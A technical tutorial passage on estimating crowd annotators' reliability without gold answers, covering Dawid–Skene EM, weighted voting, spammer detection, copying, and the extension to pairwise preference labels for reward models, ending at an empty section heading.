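An organiser who knows which answers came from the same person, and who has many answers from each, can estimate everyone's accuracy without gold questions. People who are usually right tend to agree with one another, while a guesser agrees with everyone about half the time. Weighting votes by these estimates more than halved the error of a majority vote on one real task and made no difference on another. The method fails badly when people copy one another, because copied answers agree and so raise the copiers' estimated accuracy.

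### What agreement reveals

Two annotators agree on a yes/no question when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, this happens with probability p₁p₂ + (1−p₁)(1−p₂). The formula is simpler in terms of each annotator's *edge*, e = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a guesser and 1 for someone who is always right:

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = e₁ × e₂.

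One pair isn't enough to find two edges, but three annotators form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknowns.

| Pair | Agreement rate | Product of edges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 58% | 0.16 |
| 2 and 3 | 56% | 0.12 |

Multiplying the two products that involve annotator 1 and dividing by the third gives e₁² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64. Annotator 1 therefore has an edge of 0.8 and an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation gives accuracies of 80% for annotator 2 and 60% for annotator 3.

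Dividing by a small product makes these estimates sensitive to sampling error. With 100 shared questions, each product is uncertain by about 0.1, nearly as much as the 0.12 in the denominator. Measuring that denominator to within a tenth of its value would take about 7,000 shared questions. In *Spectral Methods meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) therefore estimate each annotator's reliability using the two others whose answers are most strongly related to each other.

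### One round of Dawid–Skene by hand

A larger crowd has more pairs of annotators than unknown accuracies, and no set of accuracies fits all the agreement rates exactly. Dawid and Skene's method searches for the error rates that make the whole table of answers most probable. In general, each annotator has a *confusion matrix*, which lists the chance of each answer for each correct category. For yes/no questions, the matrix reduces to ψ, the chance of answering correctly when the correct answer is yes, and η, the chance of answering correctly when it is no.

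If the organiser knew the correct answers, the rates would be easy to calculate, and vice versa. The *expectation–maximisation* (EM) algorithm starts from the majority vote and alternates between the two:

1. The M-step treats the current probabilities of the correct answers as known and recalculates each annotator's rates.
2. The E-step treats those rates as known and recalculates the probability of each answer, using log-odds weights.

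Here is one round for four annotators, one of whom, G, is guessing. To keep the arithmetic short, each annotator has a single accuracy, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. The correct answers to the six questions are yes, yes, no, no, yes and no.

| Question | A | B | C | G | Chance of yes, from vote shares | Chance of yes, after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | 75% | 94% |
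| 2 | yes | yes | skip | yes | 100% | 92% |
| 3 | no | no | no | yes | 25% | 6% |
| 4 | no | no | yes | no | 25% | 13% |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | no | 75% | 94% |
| 6 | no | skip | yes | yes | 67% | 43% |

The M-step estimates an annotator's accuracy as the average probability that their answers are right. For A this is (0.75 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.33)/6 = 0.72. The average excludes skipped questions, so B's covers five.

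| Annotator | Estimated accuracy | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 0.96 |
| B | 80% | 1.39 |
| C | 63% | 0.55 |
| G | 53% | 0.11 |

In the E-step, A's "no" on question 6 has a weight of 0.96, while the "yes" votes from C and G have a combined weight of 0.66. The net weight of −0.30 lowers the probability of yes from 67% to 43%, which corrects the majority's only mistake.

Further rounds move the estimates towards 100% for A and B, 60% for C and 33% for G. The labels stay correct, but six answers are too few to show that anyone is perfect. G's weight also becomes negative, so the vote counts each of G's answers as evidence for the opposite label, even though G is guessing at random. Adding a few imaginary right and wrong answers to each annotator's count, as with short gold tests, prevents such extremes.

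EM never lowers the probability of the observed answers from one round to the next, but it can stop at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall. According to *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016), Dawid and Skene admitted that they didn't know how accurate the estimates were. Proofs came decades later, including one in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) of how fast the error falls for a modified version of EM.

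The number of labels needed grows quickly with the number of categories. Ibrahim and colleagues put the minimum on the order of MK² for M annotators and K categories. Another reason to split a hard question into easy ones is that it leaves fewer unknown rates to estimate. A direct choice among eight dog breeds involves 56 unknown rates per annotator, whereas three yes/no questions involve six.

### Iterative weighted majority voting

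A simpler method uses definite labels instead of probabilities. Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, use these steps for yes/no questions (this is a different Li from the one behind the μ^(−n) rule):

1. Take the majority answer to each question as correct.
2. Find the share w of each annotator's answers that match.
3. Give the annotator a weight of 2w − 1, vote again, and repeat from step 2 until the labels stop changing.

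In the small table, A matches the majority on five questions out of six, B on five out of five, C on four out of five and G on three out of six, so their weights are 0.67, 1, 0.60 and 0. On question 6, A now narrowly outvotes C, and the labels don't change after that.

This weight is twice the k/m − ½ weight for short gold tests, with the crowd's own labels replacing the gold answers. Li and Yu also tried log-odds weights, which usually did worse on their real data.

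The guarantee covers only one round of reweighting, with every annotator answering every question, and it requires an average accuracy of at least 65.5% for a crowd of 25. If 25 annotators are each right 75% of the time and answer 1,000 questions, the error rate is guaranteed only to be at most 74%. That bound is worse than a coin toss, while a plain majority vote of the same crowd is wrong only 0.3% of the time. The bound falls as the number of questions grows. For a fixed number of questions N, adding annotators lowers it only until the crowd reaches about √N, or 32 for 1,000 questions, because each extra annotator adds another uncertain weight.

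The method's main advantages are speed and robustness. In one data set, 17 annotators judged whether smiles in 159 photographs were genuine, and EM did worse than a plain majority vote. Li and Yu explain that some annotators were good at one set of photographs and bad at the rest, while others were the reverse. A single set of error rates can't describe such annotators, and the method's cruder weights gave better results than EM.

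### Spammers, hammers and messages

Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, asked how many answers per question an organiser has to buy. In their *spammer–hammer model*, a share q of annotators are "hammers", who are always right, and the rest are "spammers", who answer by tossing a coin. If the organiser knew who the hammers were, they would have to guess only when no hammer had answered a question. The error rate would then be ½(1−q)^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of answers per question. The table shows the benefit for q = 0.3.

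| Answers per question | Error of a majority vote | Error if the hammers are known |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.5% | 8.4% |
| 15 | 11.3% | 0.24% |
| 25 | 6.0% | 0.007% |

Karger and colleagues try to come close to the last column without knowing who the hammers are. They assign questions at random, so that each question has the same number of annotators and each annotator the same number of questions. With yes as +1 and no as −1, their algorithm repeatedly updates two sets of numbers, called messages:

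- The message from a question to an annotator is the sum of the *other* annotators' answers to it, each multiplied by that annotator's current reliability.
- The message from an annotator to a question is the sum, over their *other* questions, of their answer multiplied by the current message from that question.

Leaving an annotator's own votes out of the majority used to score them prevents them from confirming their own answers. In the small table, G's first estimate was 53%, partly because G's votes counted towards the majority. Comparing G only with the other annotators gives 36%, much closer to the 33% that G got right.

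To reach a target error rate ε, the method needs a number of answers per question proportional to (1/q) × log(1/ε). In the worst case, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even if it chooses each question based on earlier answers. A majority vote can need a number proportional to 1/q². For more general crowds, q is the average of (2p−1)².

The constants in the proof are too large for planning. With q = 0.3 and a target error of 1%, the proof guarantees that 565 answers per question are enough, while the lower limit for any method is about seven. The condition for learning anything useful about annotators is more practical:

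(ℓ−1)(r−1)q² > 1,

where r is the number of questions per annotator. If q = 0.3 and annotators answer three questions each, ℓ must be at least seven. Below the threshold, Karger and colleagues found that more rounds made the labels worse, and that nothing they tried did better than a majority vote. EM showed a similar threshold. In their test on Mechanical Turk, 28 people compared colours in 50 questions. The formula predicted an advantage from about five answers per question, and it appeared at about eight.

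For a pure spammer–hammer crowd, Karger and colleagues describe a scheme that gives the same large batch of questions to new annotators until two of them agree on every answer, then accepts those answers. This shortcut fails without perfect annotators. For example, two people who always answer "no" would agree on every question, so the scheme would accept their answers.

### Spectral starting points

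The messages are closely related to a standard calculation in linear algebra, the leading singular vector. If the organiser puts all the answers in a grid of +1s and −1s, the expected value of each entry is the correct answer times the annotator's edge, so without noise the grid would be one column of correct answers multiplied by one row of edges. The calculation finds the column and row that best fit the actual grid. In the simulations by Karger and colleagues, it did about as well as their messages.

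Zhang and colleagues use a related idea to initialize EM well. They divide the annotators into three groups, estimate each group's average confusion matrix from how the groups' answers vary together, and then estimate each annotator's own matrix. If the crowd is good enough and there are enough items, one round of EM then labels every item correctly with high probability.

In the version with one accuracy per annotator, the required number of items depends on the sixth power of the third-best annotator's edge, so halving that edge multiplies the requirement by 64, all else equal. The method therefore needs three good annotators, as in the three-annotator calculation above. It also needs a good enough crowd, as measured by a quantity proportional to the committee potential Φ, which also governs the log-odds vote. If Φ is below 1/8, every method gets a constant share of the labels wrong. Once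 Φ exceeds a level that grows only logarithmically with the amount of data, estimated weights can do nearly as well as known ones.

In practice, the choice of start mattered little. Zhang and colleagues measured these error rates on five real data sets:

| Task | Majority | Dawid–Skene, majority start | Dawid–Skene, spectral start | Message passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bird species | 24.1% | 11.1% | 10.1% | 11.1% |
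| Does one sentence follow from another? | 10.3% | 7.1% | 7.1% | 39.8% |
| Quality of documents | 34.9% | 30.0% | 29.8% | 52.0% |
| Four dog breeds | 19.6% | 16.7% | 16.9% | 31.7% |
| Relevance of search results | 26.9% | 15.7% | 15.9% | 42.9% |

The largest difference between the two starting points is about one bird picture out of 108. Message passing did badly on every task except the bird pictures, where every annotator labelled every picture. One likely reason is that a reliability message is a sum, not an average, so people who label more items have more influence whether or not they are more accurate. The proof avoids this by assuming that items are assigned at random and that each annotator labels the same number, but on the sentence task half the annotators labelled 20 items or fewer, while the average was 49.

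### A score for spammers

Estimated rates can also identify people who aren't worth hiring again. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, measure how much each annotator's answers depend on the truth with the score

(ψ + η − 1)².

| Annotator | ψ | η | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always answers no | 0 | 1 | 0 |
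| Always answers yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Says yes to 30% of items at random | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Often sees dogs that aren't there | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Always right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always wrong | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Unlike accuracy, the score doesn't depend on how many of the correct answers are "yes". An annotator who is always wrong gets the top score because the organiser can reverse their answers. If ψ and η are both equal to p, the score is (2p−1)², so Karger and colleagues' q is the crowd's average score.

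Raykar and Yu's algorithm, SpEM, adds a penalty to EM that pulls each annotator's estimated rates towards a score of zero, with a separate strength for each person. The pull weakens over the rounds for good annotators. For spammers it grows until the algorithm removes them and estimates the labels again from the remaining annotators.

They tested SpEM on simulated crowds with five good annotators, up to 100 spammers and 100 items. It ranked the items more accurately than EM once spammers made up more than about 70% of the crowd. It also caught almost 90% of the spammers, compared with about 40% for EM. But the 40% depends heavily on their cutoff for EM, which counted an annotator as a spammer only if the estimate of ψ + η − 1 was within 0.05 of zero. With 50 items of each kind, chance alone moves this estimate by about 0.1 for an annotator who answers by tossing a coin, so even an organiser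 who knew the correct answers would catch only 38% of these annotators with that cutoff. A cutoff of 0.2 would catch about 95%, but it would also remove some of the weaker honest annotators.

On real data, removing spammers hardly changed the labels.

| Task | Annotators removed | SpEM accuracy | EM accuracy | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bird species | 11 of 39 | 91% | 90% | 76% |
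| Does one sentence follow from another? | 12 of 164 | 93% | 93% | 92% |
| Order of two events | 3 of 76 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Emotional tone of headlines | 1 of 38 | 86% | 86% | 80% |

EM already gives spammers weights near zero, so removing them adds little. The practical benefit of SpEM is that the organiser can stop paying them. (On the sentence task, EM's advantage over a majority vote is one percentage point here but three in Zhang and colleagues' results. Each item had ten answers, so different ways of settling ties may explain this.)

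### When a plain majority is enough

Reliability weights can't help if everyone is equally reliable. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) shows when a plain majority vote is then the best possible rule. For an odd number of annotators with the same error rate whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no", it is best exactly when the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes" lies between the error rate and one minus the error rate. If annotators are wrong 30% of the time, that share must be between 30% and 70%.

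The range moves if people recognise one answer better than the other. With five annotators like the one who often sees dogs that aren't there, three "yes" votes against two "no" votes should usually mean "no", because their "no" is stronger evidence than their "yes". A plain majority is then best only if between about 91% and 99.7% of the pictures contain a dog. Purificato and colleagues also show how to check the condition with estimated rates, so an organiser can tell whether a more complicated method is worth trying.

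Recent comparisons mostly find small gains over majority voting. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 annotators and trained classifiers on their combined labels. Dawid–Skene labels raised F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by 1.2 to 1.8 points over majority labels for one type of classifier and by less than one point for a simpler type. With three votes per item, a separate reliability-weighted vote almost always tied with the majority, because one annotator had to outweigh two others to change the result. With seven votes, it was only 0.6 points ahead.

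*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) tests methods on six crowd-labelled data sets with known answers. The team's models come from the theory of exams and estimate each item's difficulty as well as each annotator's ability. They were more stable across data sets than most alternatives, but not always the best. When the team trained classifiers on the crowd's answers, some methods improved on majority voting in F1, but none significantly improved both F1 and how well the classifier's predicted probabilities matched its results.

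*Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites three earlier studies as evidence that majority voting does better than Dawid–Skene with 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators, where a complex model can fit the noise. This agrees with the earlier finding that weighted and unweighted methods rarely differed significantly on simple tasks.

Small differences between methods may also reflect how carefully the researchers tuned them. *crowd-hpo* (Herde, Lührs and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 ways to train neural networks on crowd labels, using 35 real data sets. On one set of news texts, tuning moved one method from ninth place to first, while the best method under default settings fell to fifth. An advantage of one or two points in a single study is therefore weak evidence for a method, but the 13-point gain on the birds is too large to dismiss this way.

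### Too few answers, or too few of one kind

Reliability estimates are mostly noise when there is little data per person. In Raykar and Yu's simulations, all three methods did about equally well when each annotator labelled only a few items. When yes items were rare, a plain majority vote seemed best, because there were too few of them to estimate ψ.

Typical signs are estimated accuracies of exactly 0% or 100%, and labels that change when EM starts from different values. An organiser can also resample the items and see how much each annotator's score varies. Raykar and Yu rank annotators by the lower end of the resulting range, so that a newcomer with a few lucky answers doesn't rank highest.

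### The mirror image

Agreement rates don't change if every annotator's edge changes sign. The three annotators at the start of this section could have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, or of 10%, 20% and 40% with all the correct answers reversed. Karger and colleagues therefore have to assume that annotators are right more than half the time on average. Zhang and colleagues make the same assumption when they reverse all the estimates if their average is below one half.

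Suppose five annotators would each be right 80% of the time, but three of them misread the instructions and swap yes and no. The average accuracy of the five is then 44%, so the assumption fails. Starting from the majority vote, the method will treat the two careful annotators as the ones who swapped their answers. Correct weights would make about 94% of the labels right, but these reversed weights make only about 6% right.

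The answers alone can't show which solution is right, because both fit them equally well. A few gold questions are enough to choose between the two. If one solution's labels are 94% right and the other's are 6% right, checking five labels from either one against gold answers picks the wrong solution about 0.2% of the time. Measuring each annotator's accuracy takes far more gold questions.

Karger and colleagues also suggest defining the correct answer as whatever most of the crowd would say. This makes the assumption true by definition, but then the method can't correct a mistake that most of the crowd shares.

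### Skips that depend on difficulty

The EM calculation leaves out skipped questions, as if people skipped at random. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and three equally skilled annotators answer easy ones correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 60% of the time. Two bold annotators answer everything, while the cautious third answers only the easy half. The cautious annotator's answers are 95% accurate, which gives a log-odds weight of 2.94, while each bold annotator's are 77.5% accurate, which gives a weight of 1.24.

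On easy questions, all three annotators are equally good, but the cautious one outvotes the other two combined, so the vote is right 95% of the time, compared with 99.3% under equal weights. On hard questions, the weights make the labels look too certain. If both bold annotators agree, the calculated probability that they are right is 92%, but the true probability is 69%.

The pairwise calculation can reveal the problem. The cautious annotator has only easy questions in common with the other two, so they agree with the cautious annotator very often, while the two bold annotators also share hard questions and disagree on many of them. Solving for the cautious annotator's accuracy then gives 112%, which is impossible. EM never estimates an accuracy above 100%, so it won't expose the problem in this way. An organiser who uses EM should check whether each person's agreement with the crowd differs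 between questions that many people skipped and questions that nobody skipped.

Models that include item difficulty address part of this problem. In the simplest one that Wullschleger and colleagues describe, the log-odds of a right answer are the annotator's ability minus the item's difficulty, so every annotator's weight is lower on hard items. But if annotators skip the hard items, there are few answers from which to estimate how hard those items are.

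### Correlated errors and copying

All these methods treat agreement beyond chance as evidence of accuracy. If two annotators have the same edge e and their errors have correlation ρ, then

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = e² + ρ(1 − e²).

The second term is due to shared errors, but the pairwise calculation counts it as skill. For three annotators with the same accuracy and the same correlation between every pair, it gives these estimates:

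| True accuracy | Estimate, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 66% | 75% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 91% | 93% | 100% |

Correlated errors raise the estimated accuracy of the least accurate annotators most. For example, three guessers whose errors have a correlation of only 0.25 appear to be right three times out of four.

Misleading items have the same effect even if nobody copies. In the earlier example, annotators were right about 80% of the time on clear photographs and 30% on misleading ones, for an average of 70%. Because of this difference, their errors have a correlation of 0.19, and the calculation gives an accuracy of 78%, which is too high.

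Copying is the extreme case. Suppose four honest annotators work independently and are each right 80% of the time. X is right 60% of the time, and Y and Z copy all of X's answers. In the first majority vote, the three copiers win unless all four honest annotators disagree with them. Iterative weighted majority voting then proceeds as follows:

| | True accuracy | Score after the first vote | Score after the second vote |
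|---|---|---|---|
| Each honest annotator | 80% | 72% | 56% |
| Each copier | 60% | 84% | 100% |
| Share of labels that are right | – | 76% | 60% |

After the first vote, the copiers' combined weight is 2.01 and the honest annotators' is 1.80, so the copiers decide every question from then on. The resulting labels are worse than a plain majority vote would give. Log-odds weights lead to the same result, and Zhang and colleagues' pairwise calculation gives the final scores without any rounds of voting.

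An organiser can look for copying by checking whether each pair of annotators agrees more often than two independent people with those scores would. After the first vote, two annotators with scores of 84% should agree about 72% of the time, but the copiers agree on everything. The check has to come before the second vote, because after it the copiers' scores are 100% and their perfect agreement looks normal. The honest annotators now have scores of 56% and should agree with one another 51% of the time, but they agree 68% of the time, so they look suspicious instead. A filter that removes people who disagree with the consensus would also remove them first.

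The organiser can't tell from the answers alone which group is honest, but usually can with gold questions. On 20 gold questions, the copiers would get about 12 right and each honest annotator about 16. If the organiser then counts the three copiers as one voter, even an unweighted vote is right 91% of the time. The same remedy works when several people submit answers from the same chatbot, provided the organiser can identify them.

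## Carrying the method over to preference comparisons

Most of the method for yes/no labels also works for preference comparisons, with one large change. A pair of AI responses often gets only one label, so there is no vote to weight, and the reward model's training has to account for each annotator's reliability instead. Reliability is also harder to estimate, because honest annotators disagree about which response is better, so guessers stand out less.

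### What corresponds to what

| Yes/no labelling | Preference comparison |
|---|---|
| A photograph and a question about it | A prompt and two responses to it |
| Yes or no | First or second response is better |
| Skip | "Cannot judge" |
| No counterpart | Tie: "equally good" |
| Spammer who tosses a coin | Someone who picks either side at random |
| Spammer who always answers "no" | Someone who always picks the left-hand response |
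| One accuracy for all questions | A chance of picking the better response that depends on how much better it is |
| Gold question | A pair in which one response is clearly better |

With comparisons, unlike yes/no questions, the organiser can shuffle which response appears on the left, so that each side is the better one half the time. Separate weights for the two answers are then unnecessary, and someone who always picks the left adds noise but no bias. Such a person is also easy to find if the organiser records the sides, because an honest annotator has only about a one-in-a-million chance of picking the left 20 times in a row.

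### Ties and skips

An annotator who marks a tie has compared the two responses and found them equally good. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a choice for each clip, which pulls the two scores together. A skipped pair is left out and doesn't affect the scores. If an annotator skips a pair of computer programs because they can't read the language, and the organiser records the skip as a tie, the reward model is trained to score the two programs equally even when only one of them works.

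In Rao and Kupper's 1967 model of ties, which *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) cites, people mark a tie when they don't notice enough of a difference between two responses. If they mark a tie for a third of pairs in which the responses are equally good, they will also do so for about 13% of pairs in which one response would win 90% of the time if attentive people had to choose. A tie is therefore evidence, but not proof, that two responses are close.

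Many organisers don't offer a tie option. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that an "indifferent" label is uncommon in human preference datasets, because it seems to convey nothing useful. Forcing a choice does little harm on true ties, because annotators pick at random and their choices average out to an even split, which correctly shows that neither response is better. Annotators who can't judge and would have skipped also pick at random, but the two responses may differ greatly in quality, and random picks make that difference look smaller than it is. If there is room for only one extra option, "cannot judge" is probably more valuable than a tie.

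### The Bradley–Terry model with guessers

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a reward, and the chance that people prefer the first response depends only on the gap Δ between the two rewards:

P(first preferred) = σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)).

The gap between the two responses' rewards is the log-odds of the preference, so a 90% preference means a gap of 2.20. Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

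If a share s of the labels comes from people who pick a side at random, the probability becomes

P = (1−s)σ(Δ) + s/2.

A reward model that does not account for guessers will fit the diluted preferences as if they were real. The results below use s = 0.2.

| True preference | True gap | Observed preference | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 58% | 0.32 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 82% | 1.52 |
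| 99% | 4.60 | 89% | 2.11 |

The better response is still preferred in every row, but large gaps shrink much more than small ones. Because the guessers keep every observed preference below 90%, the fitted gap for a single pair cannot exceed 2.20, however bad one of the responses is.

The shrunken gaps also don't add up. Suppose attentive people prefer A to B 90% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. The true gap between A and C is then 4.39. With the guessers included, the A-B and B-C comparisons give a total gap of 1.52 + 1.52 ≈ 3.03, while comparing A and C directly gives 2.09. No set of rewards fits all three comparisons, so the result depends partly on which pairs the organiser chose to compare.

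### Reliability inside the training loss

Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish two ways of using crowd labels. An organiser can combine them into one label per item and then train a model, or can train directly on the individual labels, with the annotators' reliabilities as extra parameters in the training loss. Training directly often performs better, and it is the only option when each pair has a single label. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* describes a collection of rated arguments with one annotator per pair, where the organiser can't measure agreement between annotators and has to check quality by assessing the annotators themselves.

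A lone label can still be checked against labels for other pairs. If many people prefer A to B and B to C, someone who prefers C to A looks suspect even if nobody else saw that pair. Responses to different prompts aren't linked this way, but the reward model connects them through their text. In the simplest case described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), training amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. If most annotators reject rambling answers, someone who keeps choosing them will disagree with the model's predictions.

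The formula with guessers shows how much such a label should count. Let q be the probability that the current reward model gives to the choice the annotator made. In each training step, the label's usual pull on the rewards is multiplied by

(1−s)q / ((1−s)q + s/2),

where s is now that annotator's own share of guesses. By Bayes' theorem, this is the probability that the label was not a guess.

| Annotator's share of guesses | Chose the response the model favours 90% | Model rates both equally | Chose the other response |
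|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The remaining steps follow the EM algorithm. Each annotator's new s is the average probability that their labels were guesses, the reward model is retrained with the new weights, and the two steps repeat. The reward model takes the place of the other voters, so its mistakes affect the weights, and an annotator who disagrees with it for a good reason loses influence too.

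### CrowdBT and the fixed ten per cent

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, gave each annotator a reliability of their own. In their model, CrowdBT, an annotator with reliability η follows the true preferences with probability η and the reversed ones otherwise:

P = ησ(Δ) + (1−η)σ(−Δ).

This is the formula for guessers in another form, with η = 1 − s/2. Someone who guesses on a fifth of the pairs (s = 0.2) has η = 0.9, and a pure guesser (s = 1) has η = 0.5. Someone with η below 0.5 tends to choose the worse response, and the method can reverse their choices.

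An item that has won all its comparisons would get an infinite score, much as an annotator with a perfect gold test would get an infinite weight. CrowdBT avoids this by adding an imaginary item and a perfect imaginary annotator, who judges that the item wins once and loses once against every real one. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues explain this in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019). Their own model, FactorBT, replaces the inattentive annotator's coin flip with a bias that can depend on irrelevant features, such as an item's position on the screen, so it covers people who always click on the left.

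Christiano and colleagues took a simpler approach in 2017. They assumed a 10% chance of a random response, which sets s = 0.1, or η = 0.95, for everyone. Using one constant doesn't distinguish careful contractors from guessers, but it does limit the effect of any one surprising label. If the model gives one response a 99% chance of being preferred, a label for the other has only 15% of the effect it would have without the constant.

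Several later models treat unreliability as weak judgment rather than random lapses. They use P = σ(βΔ), where β is 1 for a fully reliable annotator, 0 for a guesser and negative for someone who prefers the worse response. The two kinds of model differ most on easy pairs. On pairs where attentive people choose the better response 90% of the time, an annotator who guesses on a fifth of the pairs and one with β = 0.69 both choose it 82% of the time. On pairs where attentive people choose it 99% of the time, the first annotator chooses it 89% of the time and the second 96%. Very easy pairs are therefore useful for detecting inattention but much less useful for detecting weak judgment.

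We also can't use the β version to estimate how reliable the crowd is as a whole, because doubling all the rewards and halving every β leaves the probabilities unchanged. We can still tell from the choices whether one annotator is more reliable than another.

### When everyone labels every pair

A vote is possible again if several people label each pair. In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) tested this with simulated people who compared clips of simulated robots. Most of these simulated people had error rates between 15% and 40%, roughly the range an earlier study had found in humans. The method weights each person by how their choices vary together with everyone else's, using a calculation closely related to the singular-vector one that Karger and colleagues tested.

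Chhan and colleagues drew 100 crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 people. The weighted vote had a lower error rate than a plain majority in about 90% of them, usually by up to four percentage points, and the advantage was larger when people's error rates varied more. They then trained robots on the labels of two crowds of 15. They had picked one crowd because weighting reduced its error rate by about four points, and robots trained on its weighted labels did better on all three tasks. For the other crowd, weighting made little difference to the labels or to the robots' performance.

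The simulation assumes that one clip in each pair is better, so there is a right answer to vote on. With real preferences, a vote can distort what the reward model learns. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first response. A majority of 15 people will choose it 79% of the time, and a reward model trained on majority labels will learn a reward gap of 1.31 when the true gap is 0.41. Guessers have the opposite effect and shrink the gap. Training on the 15 individual choices avoids the exaggeration caused by voting, because the data then distinguish an 8 to 7 split from a unanimous choice.

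The method also requires every person to label every pair, which is expensive. The organiser must know who gave which label, because nobody can add reliability weights later without annotator identifiers. Chhan and colleagues point out that public preference datasets typically don't combine these identifiers with several labels per item.

### Do learned reliabilities help?

In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods on two real sets of comparisons with known answers. In one, 4,091 annotators judged which of two faces was older, and in the other, 624 annotators judged which of two passages was harder to read. Their own method, BoRaEM, fits the β version with EM. The figures below are the share of pairs that each method's final ranking puts in the right order.

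| Method | Faces (about 61 comparisons per annotator) | Passages (about 19 per annotator) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, everyone equal | 79.0% | 68.0% |
| CrowdBT | 79.2% | 70.0% |
| BoRaEM | 79.2% | 69.6% |

Accounting for annotators' reliability made almost no difference on the faces, where the organisers had already used gold questions to remove spammers. On the passages, it improved results by up to two points.

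The differences became large when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers to the face data, up to 44% of all annotators. Some picked at random, some always chose the same side, and some deliberately chose the wrong item. The plain Bradley–Terry ranking became much worse, while BoRaEM and similar methods still performed well. But in simulations with few comparisons per annotator and nobody deliberately choosing the wrong item, the plain model did better, because the other methods had to estimate each annotator's reliability from too little data.

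The proof for BoRaEM gives little reassurance about real data. It assumes that all rewards lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so the better item can win at most about 55% of the time. It also requires a number of comparisons that grows with the number of annotators times the number of items. For the faces, that product is 37 million, but there were only about 250,000 comparisons.

*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) also combines Bradley–Terry with an explicit quality for each rater. *REALM* (2026) applies the idea to language models, but for ordinary labels instead of preferences. It learns a single reliability for each annotator while the model trains, without any gold answers. On tasks with more than two options, its estimates for annotators with a true reliability of 0.9 were between 0.81 and 0.99. On a task with two options, its estimate for the reliable annotator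 was only 0.28, although it still ranked the annotators correctly. Guessers are hard to recognise when there are only two options, as in a preference comparison, because half of all guesses are right.

An annotator's reliability can also vary from one item to the next. In *R²LR* (2026), the annotators are AI models that score edited images. The method uses the features of each case to estimate whether the score will be informative or a guess, then revises that estimate once it has the score. The same approach could work for human annotators, such as a person who judges recipes well and legal advice badly.

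### How many gold questions it takes

An organiser who doesn't want to rely on the reward model can use gold questions, but needs many more of them when preferences are weak. For example, the organiser might want a test that a guesser passes only 5% of the time and an honest annotator fails only 20% of the time.

| How often honest annotators match the gold answer | Gold questions needed |
|---|---|
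| 90% | about 8 |
| 80% | about 15 |
| 75% | about 23 |
| 65% | about 67 |
| 60% | about 153 |

The number is roughly proportional to one over the square of how far the honest annotators' match rate exceeds 50%. Honest annotators can easily reach a 90% match rate when labeling a picture of a dog, but often can't when comparing two competent answers to the same prompt. Swapping the two error rates hardly changes the length of the long tests, lowering 67 to 65.

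The source of the gold answer matters too. If 75% of people prefer one response and the gold answer is whatever most people prefer, an honest annotator matches it 75% of the time. If the gold answer is instead the opinion of a single expert, who has a 75% chance of preferring that response, the annotator matches it only 62.5% of the time. The test then needs about 97 questions instead of 23.

Pure guessers are also easier to detect than the many careless annotators who work properly on most pairs and guess on the rest. By the same calculation, telling someone who guesses on a fifth of the pairs from someone who never guesses takes about 120 gold questions if careful annotators match the gold answers 90% of the time, and about 1,600 if they match 65% of the time.

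Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, studied this problem with four real preference datasets. They calculated the lowest error that any expert check could achieve, even with exact knowledge of what share of people would prefer each response. For three of the datasets, reaching a reasonable error took between 100 and 500 checked labels per annotator. The fourth, in which most preferences were clear, needed far fewer. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, the organiser would have to check a few hundred of them, so it might make as much sense to pay the experts to do the labelling.

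### Asking the same person twice

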